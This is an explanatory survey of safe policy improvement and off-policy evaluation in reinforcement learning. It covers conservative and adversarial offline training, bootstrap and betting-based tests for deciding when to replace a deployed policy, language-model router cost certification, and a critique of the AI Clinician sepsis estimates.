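With a neural network, nobody can calculate ζ. If states are continuous, N(s) is 1 for the states in the log and 0 for all others. Kumar and colleagues assume that C_r and C_T exist but give no values for them, and the finite-state formula for C_T grows without limit as the number of states increases. The theorem also describes the policy that exactly maximises the penalised value, a policy that network training only approximates. Kumar and colleagues prove some lower bounds for linear models and an idealised kind of network, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

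The theorem also compares the new policy with π̂, the action frequencies in the log. If several older policies produced the log, π̂ reflects their mixture, which may be worse than the incumbent.

An organisation therefore can't learn whether to switch policies by choosing δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.03 and running CQL. CQL may well produce a better candidate, but the organisation needs some other test to decide whether to deploy it. Later variants have the same problem. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) argues that CQL is often too pessimistic in practice. The paper's method penalises unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions, but its safety theorem contains the same unknown constants.

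### Training against the worst plausible comparison

CQL lowers its estimate of the new policy's value, but the decision to replace the deployed policy depends on the difference between the two policies' values. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) make that difference the training objective of ATAC, introduced in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. ATAC resembles Petrik and colleagues' comparison of both policies under the same model, and ARMOR later applied the idea to models of the environment.

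ATAC trains two networks with opposite goals. The actor is the new policy, π. The critic is a function f that assigns action-values, and it tries to make the actor look worse than the behaviour policy while still fitting the log. The actor maximises, and the critic minimises,

average over the log of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

where f(s, π) is the critic's average value for the actions π would take, and a is the logged action. The critic also pays a penalty of β times its squared inconsistency with the logged rewards and next states. A small β lets the critic ignore the data, which makes the actor very cautious.

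With unlimited data, a short argument shows that the actor can't end up worse than the behaviour policy:

1. The critic could always choose the actor's true action-values, which fit the data perfectly and so carry no penalty. With those values, the expression above equals the actor's true advantage over the behaviour policy, up to a constant factor.
2. The critic chooses whatever is worst for the actor, so the actor's score is never higher than its true advantage.
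3. The actor can score zero by copying the behaviour policy. The best actor therefore scores at least zero, and its true advantage is at least zero too.

This holds for every β, a property called robust policy improvement. It eases the tuning problem that makes RaMDP hard to use when only logged data is available. The choice of β still affects how much the policy improves. In the two-action example, ATAC with β = 50 picks B about 19% of the time, the same as CQL with α = 0.01.

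With a finite log, the new policy can be worse. If B's true success rate is 0.45 and the observed 0.56 was luck, picking B 19% of the time loses 0.7 percentage points. The finite-data guarantee allows for such errors, which shrink as the log grows, but it no longer holds for every β.

The proof also makes assumptions about the networks that nobody can check for a particular actor and critic. The critic must be able to represent the true action-values of every policy the actor might try, and the result of applying a one-step Bellman update to any function it can represent, a condition called Bellman completeness. The actor must be able to copy the behaviour policy, and its training must have "no regret", meaning that in the long run it does as well on average as the best fixed policy would have done against the same critics.

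Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to problems with a separate safety cost, such as collisions, which a second critic estimates. They prove that the new policy can do at least as well as a reference policy while being equally safe, again over a range of settings. Their proof doesn't require Bellman completeness, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N instead of 1/N^(1/3), where N is the number of records. Reducing the shortfall tenfold therefore takes 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times.

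The reference policy can be the incumbent even if an older policy produced the log, as long as the log covers what the incumbent does. But the program must be able to compute what the incumbent would do in any state. If it can't, Wei and colleagues suggest training a policy to imitate the behaviour policy from the log and using that as the reference. As with CQL, the guarantee contains unknown constants, so an organisation can't use it to approve a particular policy.

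### Testing the policy during training

*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) adds a test for whether the trained policy should replace the incumbent. In each cycle, the program takes a new batch of logged episodes, trains the policy on part of it and uses the rest to compute a bootstrap lower bound on the policy's value. It approves the policy once the bound exceeds the average return in the log. Until then, the incumbent keeps running and supplies another batch. The method works with any learner, and it estimates the incumbent's action probabilities, so they don't have to be known.

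The method was tested on a shortened version of mountain car. A partly trained policy that acted at random 30% of the time produced the logs. Each batch had 300 episodes, 20 for training and 280 for testing, and the program stopped after ten batches. The confidence level was 95%. The three learners were behavioural cloning, Double DQN and BCQ, which only considers actions that are reasonably common in the log.

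The experiments also compared three estimators of the policy's value: weighted importance sampling, simulation in a model fitted to the test episodes, and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Double DQN and BCQ both learned policies better than the incumbent, but the bound from importance sampling never exceeded the incumbent's value. The bounds from the other two estimators did. With Double DQN, they exceeded it at the fourth batch, after 80 training episodes and 1,120 test episodes.

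Radi's thesis, *A Framework for Safe Evaluation of Offline Learning* (2022), adds a task in which the policy swings a pendulum upright, with 100 training and 400 test episodes per batch. The table shows the gap between the lower bound and the policy's true value, averaged over 40 runs. Returns ranged roughly from −100 to −10 on mountain car and from −1,200 to 0 on the pendulum.

| Task and learner | Importance sampling | Fitted model | Doubly robust |
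|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, cloning | 28.7 | 22.7 | 17.6 |
| Mountain car, BCQ | 43.7 | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| Mountain car, Double DQN | 49.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Pendulum, cloning | 268.5 | 33.5 | 161.1 |
| Pendulum, BCQ | 602.5 | 25.0 | 307.1 |
| Pendulum, BEAR | 432.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |

Importance sampling did best with cloned policies, which stay close to the incumbent, so it was least useful for the policies most worth adopting. The fitted model did well because both tasks are easy to model. On mountain car, the program had to learn only how the car moves, since the reward and the end of the episode follow from its position. Radi reports that the approach failed to give tight bounds on a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. A bootstrap measures chance variation between episodes, so it won't reveal an error that all the fitted models share.

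The bounds exceeded the true value in about 5% of runs or fewer, except in two cases slightly above 5%. This is weak evidence, because each rate comes from only 40 runs. A bound with a true error rate of 10% would still have a 22% chance of making at most two errors in 40 runs. Radi and colleagues also used the simulator to choose how much to train, which an organisation with only a log can't do.

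A more serious problem is that the program tests up to ten policies and stops at the first one that passes. Radi notes that the guarantee covers each test separately, and suggests relying on it only for the last one. But that is the test the approved policy passed, possibly by luck. With ten independent tests at δ = 0.05, the chance of approving a worse policy could reach 40% unless the program divides δ by the number of tests.

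The thesis also applies the method to records of 19,418 patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. Just over 9% of patients died, so the clinicians' policy had a value of about 0.82.

Radi trained BCQ on 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30% after every 10,000 updates, 30 times in all. The importance-sampling estimate rose above the clinicians' value, but its lower bound did not. The fitted model predicted the patients' course too poorly to be useful. The doubly robust estimates went outside the possible range from −1 to 1, so Radi clipped them, and the lower bound roughly reached the clinicians' value before falling again. A hospital that looked only at the importance-sampling estimate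 would have switched to the BCQ policy, but the lower bound gave no clear reason to.

All 30 tests used the same patients because there were too few to set aside new ones for each test. So if one of the bounds had cleared the threshold, it would have been hard to know whether to believe it.

### How well estimators rank trained policies

An organisation that trains many policies could use an estimator to shortlist a few for a live trial. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), known as DOPE, provided a standard test of how well estimators do this. It supplied logs and trained policies whose true values were known from simulation, and measured each estimator's error, how well it ranked the policies, and how far the best of its top k choices fell short of the best policy available. Radi cites it as evidence that off-policy evaluation is difficult on continuous control tasks.

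None of these measures involves the incumbent. An estimator can rank five policies perfectly when all five are worse than the policy in use. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a measure that does include it:

SharpeRatio@k = (best true value among the top k − behaviour policy's value) / standard deviation of the top k's true values

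Suppose the behaviour policy is worth 0.50. One estimator's top three policies are worth 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, and another's are worth 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. Both lists contain the same best policy, so DOPE's measure of shortfall gives them the same score. But a live trial of the second list would expose people to two policies worse than the behaviour policy. The SharpeRatio@3 is 6.1 for the first list and 0.8 for the second.

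The measure can also be misleadingly high when policies are nearly identical. Three policies worth 0.511, 0.510 and 0.509 score 13.5, although the gain is tiny. Because the measure requires the true values, researchers can use it to compare estimators on a benchmark, but an organisation can't use it to judge how good its own shortlist is.

Newer results suggest that no estimator is best everywhere. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies single decisions about which k people should receive a limited resource. It compares importance weighting with a predictive model for picking the best policy from a list. On one data set, Jobs, the predictive model picked the best policy less often than importance weighting in all six versions of the experiment. Across all the data sets, the method that lost less value changed when the list grew from three policies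 to seven. The paper also reports a "SharpeRatio", which divides a policy's estimated value by the variation of that estimate between runs and does not involve the behaviour policy, so figures under that name are not always comparable.

### Small updates with fresh data

Delgrange and colleagues carry the theory of safe policy improvement over to online training, in which the program collects new data after each update. Their method, DeepSPI, trains a policy together with a world model, a network that predicts rewards and next states in a compressed form. If the new policy stays close enough to the old one, its true gain is at least its gain in the world model minus

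ζ = L × (e_R/γ + K e_T) × [ 1 / (1/ρ − γ) + 1 / (1 − γ) ]

L is the average episode length, and e_R and e_T are the model's average errors for rewards and transitions. K measures how sharply values can change between similar states. ρ is the largest ratio by which the update raises any action's probability, and must be below 1/γ.

Unlike CQL's theorem, this one uses average errors that a program can measure on data from the current policy, and it doesn't need a count for every state and action. But ζ is still far too large to be useful. Suppose γ = 0.99, ρ = 1.005, episodes last 1,000 steps, the model predicts rewards perfectly and its transition error is 0.01. With K = 100, which ordinary smoothness constants of 1 would give, ζ is about 299,000, while no policy can be worth more than 100 if rewards are at most 1.

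The limit on ρ also forces very small steps. With γ = 0.95, an update can raise an action's probability by at most about 5% of its current value, so raising B's probability from 5% to 50% would take at least 45 updates. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1%. DeepSPI enforces the limit only loosely, using the clipping rule from PPO, a standard online algorithm, to remove the incentive to go beyond a chosen ratio. PPO's usual setting allows changes of 10% or 20%, well outside what the theorem covers when γ = 0.99.

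Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games with added randomness, where it scored higher overall than both PPO and PPO with an ordinary world model. They also tested a version that improves the policy using only episodes simulated in the world model, which is closer to the situation of an organisation that can't try out its candidate policy. This version learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the methods that learned from real play.

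## The smallest log that can justify a switch

When a test fails to approve a candidate, the organisation can't tell whether it needs a better test or a larger log. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, calculates the smallest average number of logged episodes with which any valid test could approve a given switch. The paper also presents a test that needs close to that number of episodes and lets the analyst check the result after each one.

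Ordinary confidence bounds don't allow continuous checking, because each test adds to the risk of error, as the second test on a larger log did in the advertising example. An analyst who keeps recomputing such a bound will eventually see it cross the threshold by chance, even if the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses bounds that hold at every log size at once.

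### Testing by betting

Wang's test treats the log as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the candidate is better than the incumbent. After each episode, the program multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λX, where X = (W − 1) × R

Here R is the episode's total reward and W is its importance weight, so X equals, on average, the candidate's gain over the incumbent. The stake, λ, must be small enough that no episode can push wealth below zero. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, X averages zero or less, so the bet gains nothing on average. The organisation approves the switch when wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

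To see why this limits false approvals, suppose 1,000 organisations each start with a wealth of 1, test a worthless candidate, and stop if their wealth reaches 20. Fair or losing bets can't increase their combined wealth of 1,000 on average, so on average at most 50 of them, or 5%, can reach 20, no matter how long they bet or how often they check their wealth. Ville's inequality is the general form of this argument. It still holds if the gambler changes the stake before each episode, as long as the change depends only on earlier episodes.

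### Side bets on the logged actions

The gambler can also bet on which action the incumbent will take next. The log records the incumbent's probabilities, so the program can offer these side bets at fair odds. The side bets earn nothing on average in any environment, but they can offset losses on the main bet.

In the two-action example, the incumbent picks A 95% of the time and B 5%, and the candidate always picks B. Suppose the true success rates equal the observed ones, 0.50 for A and 0.56 for B. The table shows how each kind of record changes the gambler's wealth under the best possible bets.

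| Logged record | Probability | Multiplier, main bet only | Multiplier with side bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 47.5% | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| A fails | 47.5% | 1 | 1.006 |
| B succeeds | 2.8% | 1.113 | 1.113 |
| B fails | 2.2% | 1 | 0.885 |

With the main bet alone, a failure leaves wealth unchanged because the reward is zero, even though a failure is evidence for the candidate if the incumbent picked A and against it if the incumbent picked B. The side bet pays 0.006 when the incumbent picks A and loses 0.115 when it picks B, which is fair at odds of 95 to 5. The side bet offsets the main bet's losses when A succeeds, so the gambler can double the stake from 0.006 to 0.012.

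After the 1,000 records in the original example, wealth would have grown from 1 to 1.18 with the main bet alone and to 1.41 with both bets. These values are far below 20, so the switch is still not justified.

The side bets are fair only if the recorded probabilities are right. Suppose the incumbent picks B 4% of the time, but the log records 5%. A gambler who bets on A at the recorded odds could then reach a wealth of 20 in roughly 2,700 records, whether or not the candidate is any good. Wang leaves unknown logging probabilities to future work, so the method doesn't suit logs of decisions by doctors or clerks. It also assumes that the incumbent and the environment stay the same from one episode to the next.

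### The certification exponent

Because the program multiplies wealth after each episode, the speed of the test depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. The certification exponent, K*, is the highest average that any combination of main and side bets can achieve. Wang proves that K* also measures how hard it is to tell the real environment from the most similar one in which the candidate is no better:

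K* = the smallest value of Σ P(τ) ln( P(τ) / Q(τ) )

The sum is over all possible episodes τ. P(τ) is the probability of τ in the real log, and Q(τ) is its probability in an alternative environment where the candidate doesn't improve on the incumbent. The alternative may differ from the real environment in any way, but the incumbent's action probabilities must stay the same.

In the two-action example, both actions succeed 50.3% of the time in the most similar alternative. Each multiplier in the table's last column is the real probability divided by the alternative one, such as 0.56/0.503 = 1.113 for a success with B. K* is about 0.00034.

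Any test whose false-approval rate is at most δ in every possible environment needs an average of at least

ln(1/δ) / K*

episodes to approve the switch. With δ = 0.05 and K* = 0.01, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 episodes. Reducing δ to 0.005 raises it to about 530.

The two-action example needs at least 8,700 records on average, or 18,200 with the main bet alone. An ordinary test that directly compares the two success rates on a fixed number of records needs about 8,900 for an 80% chance of approving the switch. Continuous checking may therefore require few extra records here.

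No test can beat this limit, because a faster test would approve too many bad switches. Wang proves that a test that stops after n episodes on average must approve the switch in the most similar alternative environment with probability at least e^(−nK*). With K* = 0.01, a test that averaged 100 episodes would falsely approve the switch there at least 37% of the time. The limit applies to the average, so a single run can finish sooner.

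The best bets depend on the real environment, which nobody knows. Wang's method therefore estimates the environment from earlier episodes, starts with cautious bets, and updates them each time the log grows by about 15%. As δ shrinks, the average number of episodes it needs approaches the lower limit.

The estimate must use the incumbent's recorded action probabilities instead of the action frequencies observed in the log. Otherwise the gambler mistakes chance variation in the actions for an opportunity to profit. On one task with a lower limit of 334 episodes, using the recorded probabilities cut the median number of episodes needed from 6,555 to 440. Estimates of K* from the raw frequencies of the first 100 episodes averaged 0.285, when the true value was 0.021. An organisation that planned its data collection from such an estimate would expect to need less than a tenth of the episodes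 it actually needs.

### When no log is large enough, and when a few records are

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, K* is zero, and a valid test has at most a δ chance of approving the switch, no matter how much data there is. In most cases where the candidate is better, K* is positive and finite.

K* is infinite if the log can contain an outcome that is possible only if the candidate is better. Suppose action A shows a visitor no advertisement and so can never earn a click, while B shows one. A single click then proves that always choosing B is an improvement. If B earns a click 56% of the time and the incumbent chooses it 5% of the time, the first click comes after about 36 records on average, regardless of δ.

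The incumbent may also never take some actions that the candidate would take. Wang proves that a test can approve the switch only if the candidate still beats the incumbent when every unlogged action is assigned the worst possible reward. Suppose the incumbent is worth 0.503 and the candidate earns an average of 0.60 on the 90% of cases where it picks a logged action. Counting the other 10% as zero gives 0.54, so a large enough log can justify the switch. If the candidate picks logged actions in only 80% of cases, the figure is 0.48, and no log can justify the switch.

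The clipped bound described earlier also counts missing outcomes as zero. Wang's result shows that no valid test can give them a higher value without further information. In 40 random problems with unlogged actions, 26 candidates could never pass, and 18 of those were truly better than the incumbent.

### Why a better estimator doesn't change the limit

When the action probabilities are known, the correction in a doubly robust estimate is equivalent to a set of fair side bets. The best combination of bets already takes these into account, so K* does not depend on the estimator, though a better estimator can bring a test closer to that limit.

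Estimators usually choose their corrections to minimise variance, while Wang's method chooses side bets to maximise the growth of wealth. When the gain is small, the two aims nearly coincide, and K* is close to

gain² / (2 × variance)

where the variance is that of the most precise unbiased estimate, per record. In the two-action example this gives 0.000347, and the exact value is 0.000343. For larger gains the approximation can be very poor. On 189 random problems, K* was between 0.014 and 19.4 times the approximation, although the median was 1.03. An organisation that plans its log size with the usual variance formula could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than ten in either direction.

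### Earlier sequential tests

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, had already used betting to compare policies that make a single decision per case. They proposed "gated deployment", in which a candidate stays in staging while the incumbent collects data, and replaces the incumbent once the evidence is strong enough. Their gambler makes one side bet, on the importance weight, whose average is always 1. With only two actions and no other information about the case, this is the only possible side bet, so their set of bets includes the best one for the two-action example. With more actions or more steps, many other side bets are possible, and Wang's method uses them all.

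In a test of gated deployment on handwritten digit recognition, the candidate was right about 17 percentage points more often than the incumbent. With an error rate of 1%, the log justified the switch after 657 records. A live test would have needed 440, half of them from the candidate. Avoiding the live test took about 50% more data, even though the gain was large and the incumbent had at least a 1% chance of picking each digit.

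Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the approach to incumbents that change as they learn, which is common in online services. Their bounds also don't depend on the largest possible importance weight. In their example, a trial offers a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights are 5, but a bound based on the largest possible weight would have to allow for a weight of 1,000.

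*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses these bounds to find the best of several candidates, dropping a candidate when its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but with roughly the inverse square of the gap between the best two, so halving that gap requires about four times as many records. Because the method evaluates each policy separately, it can't benefit when errors in two candidates' estimates cancel.

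### Certifying cost limits for language-model routers

A router is a policy that chooses which language model answers each request. Its operator may care less about the average cost than about keeping, for example, at least 95% of requests within a budget. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026) found in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* that the amount of data needed to certify such a limit depends heavily on what the operator retains from the log.

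The experiment used RouterBench, a table of results for 36,481 prompts on five language models, and simulated logs in which each request went to a randomly chosen model. It included 32 candidate routers. A test that added up the importance weights of over-budget requests needed about 1,900 logged requests for a 90% chance of certifying a router at the 95% level. A similar test that added up the weights of within-budget requests needed 26,700.

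The second test needs more data because it doesn't keep track of which model went over budget. Suppose two models are each logged half the time. A request within budget has a weight of 2 for a router that always uses the model logged for that request, and 0 for a router that always uses the other model. A request over budget counts as 0 for both routers, so the summary doesn't show which model was responsible. Wang's main bet has the same weakness, since a failure has a payoff of 0 whichever action caused it. This matters because overruns are rare, and a small number of them distinguishes a safe router from an unsafe one.

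Bourigault and Bourigault prove that, for one family of problems, any test that uses only the within-budget summaries needs on the order of p/(1 − p) times as much data, where p is the required fraction within budget. For p = 95%, p/(1 − p) is 19.

The remedy requires no new data. For each candidate, the operator also stores the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares, and can then recover the over-budget figures by subtraction. With 3,640 logged requests, the repaired test always certified a router, and the deployed routers had an average quality of 0.607. The unrepaired test almost always fell back on a reference router with a quality of 0.305.

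A test that uses the weights' known average of 1 did about as well as the best over-budget test, so the problem doesn't affect every method. Like Wang's method, these tests need known logging probabilities, and they apply only when each request involves a single decision. The 1,900-request test is also valid only if the log size was chosen in advance.

### Results on memory tasks, the Tiger problem and random trees

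Wang compared the new method with older tests on three kinds of small simulated problem, usually with δ = 0.001. In the memory tasks, one episode in ten begins with a cue. After up to two irrelevant steps, the policy chooses between a safe action, which succeeds 80% of the time, and a risky one, which succeeds only if there was a cue. The candidate policy takes the risky action only after a cue. The table shows the median number of episodes each test needed to justify the switch.

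| Task | Lower limit | Wang's method | Main bet only | Doubly robust bet | Clipped bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no delay | 25 | 31 | 52 | 73 | 1,024 |
| Memory, one step | 60 | 76 | 182 | 159 | 2,048 |
| Memory, two steps | 151 | 200 | 442 | 387 | 4,096 |
| Random tree | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | 3,374 | 65,536 |

On the memory tasks, Thomas and colleagues' clipped bound and two other older bounds needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes as Wang's method, or failed to approve the switch within the experiment's limit. Part of the difference arises because the older bounds aren't valid under continuous checking, so the program checked them only each time the log had doubled, with a correction for repeated tests. Waiting for the next check can at most double the number of episodes, so most of the difference comes from the bounds themselves and the correction.

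Betting on a single number per episode is a stronger alternative. On the memory tasks, the best of these simpler bets needed 1.05 to 2.65 times as many episodes as Wang's method, so the method's practical advantage is much smaller than the comparison with the older bounds suggests.

The Tiger problem is a standard test of decisions with hidden information. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the policy can listen for it, at a small penalty, and hear the correct door 85% of the time. The candidate policy keeps listening until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. Side bets were more useful here. With episodes of at most five steps, Wang's method needed a median of 725 episodes against a lower limit of 480, while the main bet alone needed 2,191.

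On 24 randomly generated decision trees, Wang's method took between 1.17 and 1.64 times the lower limit. Across all three groups of problems, the range was 1.13 to 1.64. These ratios make the method look slightly better than it is, because they compare a median with a lower limit on the average, and occasional long runs would raise the average.

A simpler bet can need fewer episodes than Wang's method. On the random tree in the table, a doubly robust bet fitted to the data needed 7% fewer, and one based on the true environment, which no organisation could know, needed 18% fewer. The doubly robust correction happened to be nearly optimal for that tree, while Wang's method needed episodes to learn many more side bets. Some form of doubly robust bet was faster on three of the 24 trees, by at most 7%. Doubly robust bets were usually much slower, however, needing a median of at least three times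 as many episodes.

The false-approval rates were within the guarantee. Wang ran the method on 21 problems in the alternative environment that is hardest to tell from the real one. With δ = 0.05, it wrongly approved the candidate in 2.5% of 6,300 runs. Each run lasted at most 1,000 episodes, so longer runs might have added some errors.

The tasks were much easier than most real decisions. In the memory tasks, the candidate succeeds 82% of the time and the incumbent as little as 42%, which is why a few dozen episodes can be enough. The exact method must also list every possible episode. Updating the bets once took up to two seconds with 512 possible episodes and 210 seconds with 2,048. For a real log of customer visits, there could be billions of possible episodes.

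Wang therefore offers an approximate version that keeps the same guarantee without needing the list. Wang tested it on a task with a cue followed by up to 40 distracting steps, where the candidate was worth 0.05 more than the incumbent. The simplest form needed a median of 2,462 episodes to approve the switch with five distracting steps and 8,045 with 40. With a gain of only 0.02 and 40 steps, it approved the switch within 65,536 episodes in 60% of runs. On problems small enough to calculate the lower limit on the number of episodes, it needed 1.7 to 2.2 times that limit.

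### Incumbents that use the whole history

In the memory tasks, each irrelevant step more than doubles the lower limit, because the candidate always takes the same action there and the incumbent picks it only half the time. If the reward comes at the end of the episode, Wang proves that K* can be at most about

P(match) × ln( V(candidate) / V(incumbent) )

P(match) is the probability that the incumbent's entire sequence of actions in an episode is one the candidate could have produced. The approximation is good when matching episodes are rare. In the earlier example with three decisions, the candidate always picks B, and only one episode in 8,000 matches. If the candidate is worth 0.6, the incumbent is worth 0.5, and δ = 0.05, any valid test needs at least 131,000 episodes on average.

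This limit holds for tests that allow the next outcome to depend on everything earlier in the episode. SPIBB and other methods that assume a Markov decision process can combine records from different histories, so they may need fewer records, but this saving is reliable only if the assumption holds. In the memory task, Wang tried a test that assumes the irrelevant steps don't affect the outcome. With three such steps, this raised the exponent by a factor of 13. In an environment that violated the assumption, the test wrongly approved the candidate in every run.

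Theorists have looked for weaker conditions that keep the amount of data manageable when part of the state is hidden. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, require that past observations distinguish the hidden states well and that future observations help to identify them. They prove that fitting a model of the environment then works with a moderate amount of data if the incumbent ignores the past, or if a single observation identifies the hidden state. They leave open the case where the incumbent uses the history and identification takes several observations, but suspect it is intractable.

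Two papers have since proved them right. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) describes two corridors that look identical. At each step, the policy can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular corridor. The final reward depends on the corridor. The candidate always continues, so its value depends on which corridor the first move leads to. Once the incumbent uses a gate, the rest of the episode contains no information about that first move.

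Coverage looks good by the usual measures, since the incumbent takes every action at least a sixth of the time and visits both corridors often. But the probability that an episode contains no gate falls by a third with each extra step, so even an analyst who knows everything except where the first move leads needs 43 episodes of four steps, or 143,982 episodes of 24 steps, to find the candidate's value with 90% reliability. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a harsher example, where the required number of episodes quadruples with each step. With ten steps and 50,000 episodes, every estimator has at least a 37.5% chance of a large error in one of two plausible environments.

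These are constructed worst cases, and Wang's exponent shows whether a particular pair of policies has the same problem. If it does, the organisation needs different data. In Jajoo's example, seven episodes collected by running the candidate itself are enough, whatever the episode length. Luo and colleagues show that recording more in each episode can also help. If a sensor reads the hidden state before the incumbent resets it, and further readings after the reset reveal the sensor's bias, the number of episodes needed no longer grows with episode length.

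## Treatment policies for sepsis learned from hospital records

Doctors are hard to evaluate as a deployed policy because they use a patient's whole history, nobody records the probabilities with which they choose treatments, and some of what they know never enters the record. The best-known attempt to improve on their decisions using logs is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses for sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) estimated that the program's recommendations were better than doctors' actual treatments, but wrote that it needed clinical trials before use. A hospital that switched without a trial would be relying only on their estimate.

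### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

The program chooses doses of intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give.

The training data came from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, the database that Radi also used. Komorowski and colleagues used 80% of them to learn policies and 20% to choose among the results. For the final test they used a second database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. The policy took shape in four steps:

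1. **States.** They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted these steps into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state.
2. **Actions.** Each drug had five dose levels, one of them zero, which gives 25 combinations.
3. **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100 and a patient who died earned −100, with γ = 0.99.
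4. **Policy.** They estimated the transition probabilities by counting, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and found the policy with the highest value in the estimated model.

The training set has roughly 197,000 four-hour steps, an average of about ten for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action. SPIBB would copy the doctors' probabilities for rare actions, whereas the AI Clinician never takes those actions. It can choose whichever remaining action has the highest estimated value, however noisy that estimate is.

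The resulting policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. In the second database, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time.

### The estimated gain over doctors

Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 policies, each with its own clustering, and estimated their values with weighted importance sampling. They kept the policy with the highest bootstrap lower bound and tested it on the second database, where they had to use death in hospital as the outcome instead of death within 90 days.

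| Policy | Median estimated value | Middle half of the bootstrap estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 56.9 | 54.7 to 58.8 |
| AI Clinician | 84.5 | 84.3 to 87.7 |

Testing the selected policy on fresh records was a sound precaution. If 500 policies were equally good and the errors in their estimated values were independent, the policy with the highest estimate would look about three standard errors better than it was.

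But the gain is suspiciously large. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die, less than half of the 16.4% who died in the second database. With discounting, the implied death rate is even lower. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed over the previous 10 to 15 years, so it would be remarkable if different doses of two old treatments halved them.

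The comparison also depends on how one estimates the doctors' probabilities. Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimated those probabilities with 500 different clusterings. The AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them. In the other third, a hospital using this test would have kept the doctors' policy. The test is strict because it evaluates the two policies separately, but the procedure for choosing a policy favoured clusterings that happened to give high estimates.

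### How few patients count

A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had described several ways such estimates go wrong in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were among the co-authors. The group trained a similar policy on MIMIC-III, also with 750 states and 25 actions, so their figures are for that policy and not for the AI Clinician itself.

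The test set had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the treatment the policy recommends at every step, and the others had a weight of zero.

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which depends on the patients' importance weights w:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is 1,000 if 1,000 patients have equal weights, but 1.2 if one has a weight of 100 and the other 999 have weights of 0.01, because that one patient's outcome almost entirely determines the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues counted 25 patients with nonzero weights, and the effective sample size cannot exceed that count. With 25 patients and a death rate of 20%, the standard error is eight percentage points.

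The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. If doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time at each step, a four-step stay has a 24% chance of matching throughout, and a 13-step stay has a 1% chance. Even a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps.

Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient's weight above zero. But if doctors took both actions equally often, one disagreement with the recommended action still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would, so the softening does little to raise the effective sample size.

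If the same share of patients matched in the second database, about 500 would count. That would make random error much less serious, but most of them would still be patients with short stays.

Gottesman and colleagues also tried other estimators, but these did not establish whether the learned policy was better than the doctors'. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The estimated model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although with their discount factor of 0.95, saving every patient would be worth only about 50 unless stays also became shorter. A weighted doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors, but it relied partly on the same optimistic model, and the apparent advantage disappeared when the model was removed.

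### The policy of giving no drugs

In the estimate without the model, the best policy was to never give either drug. Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed a similar result in the AI Clinician's published charts (*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). For most of the 500 clusterings, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy.

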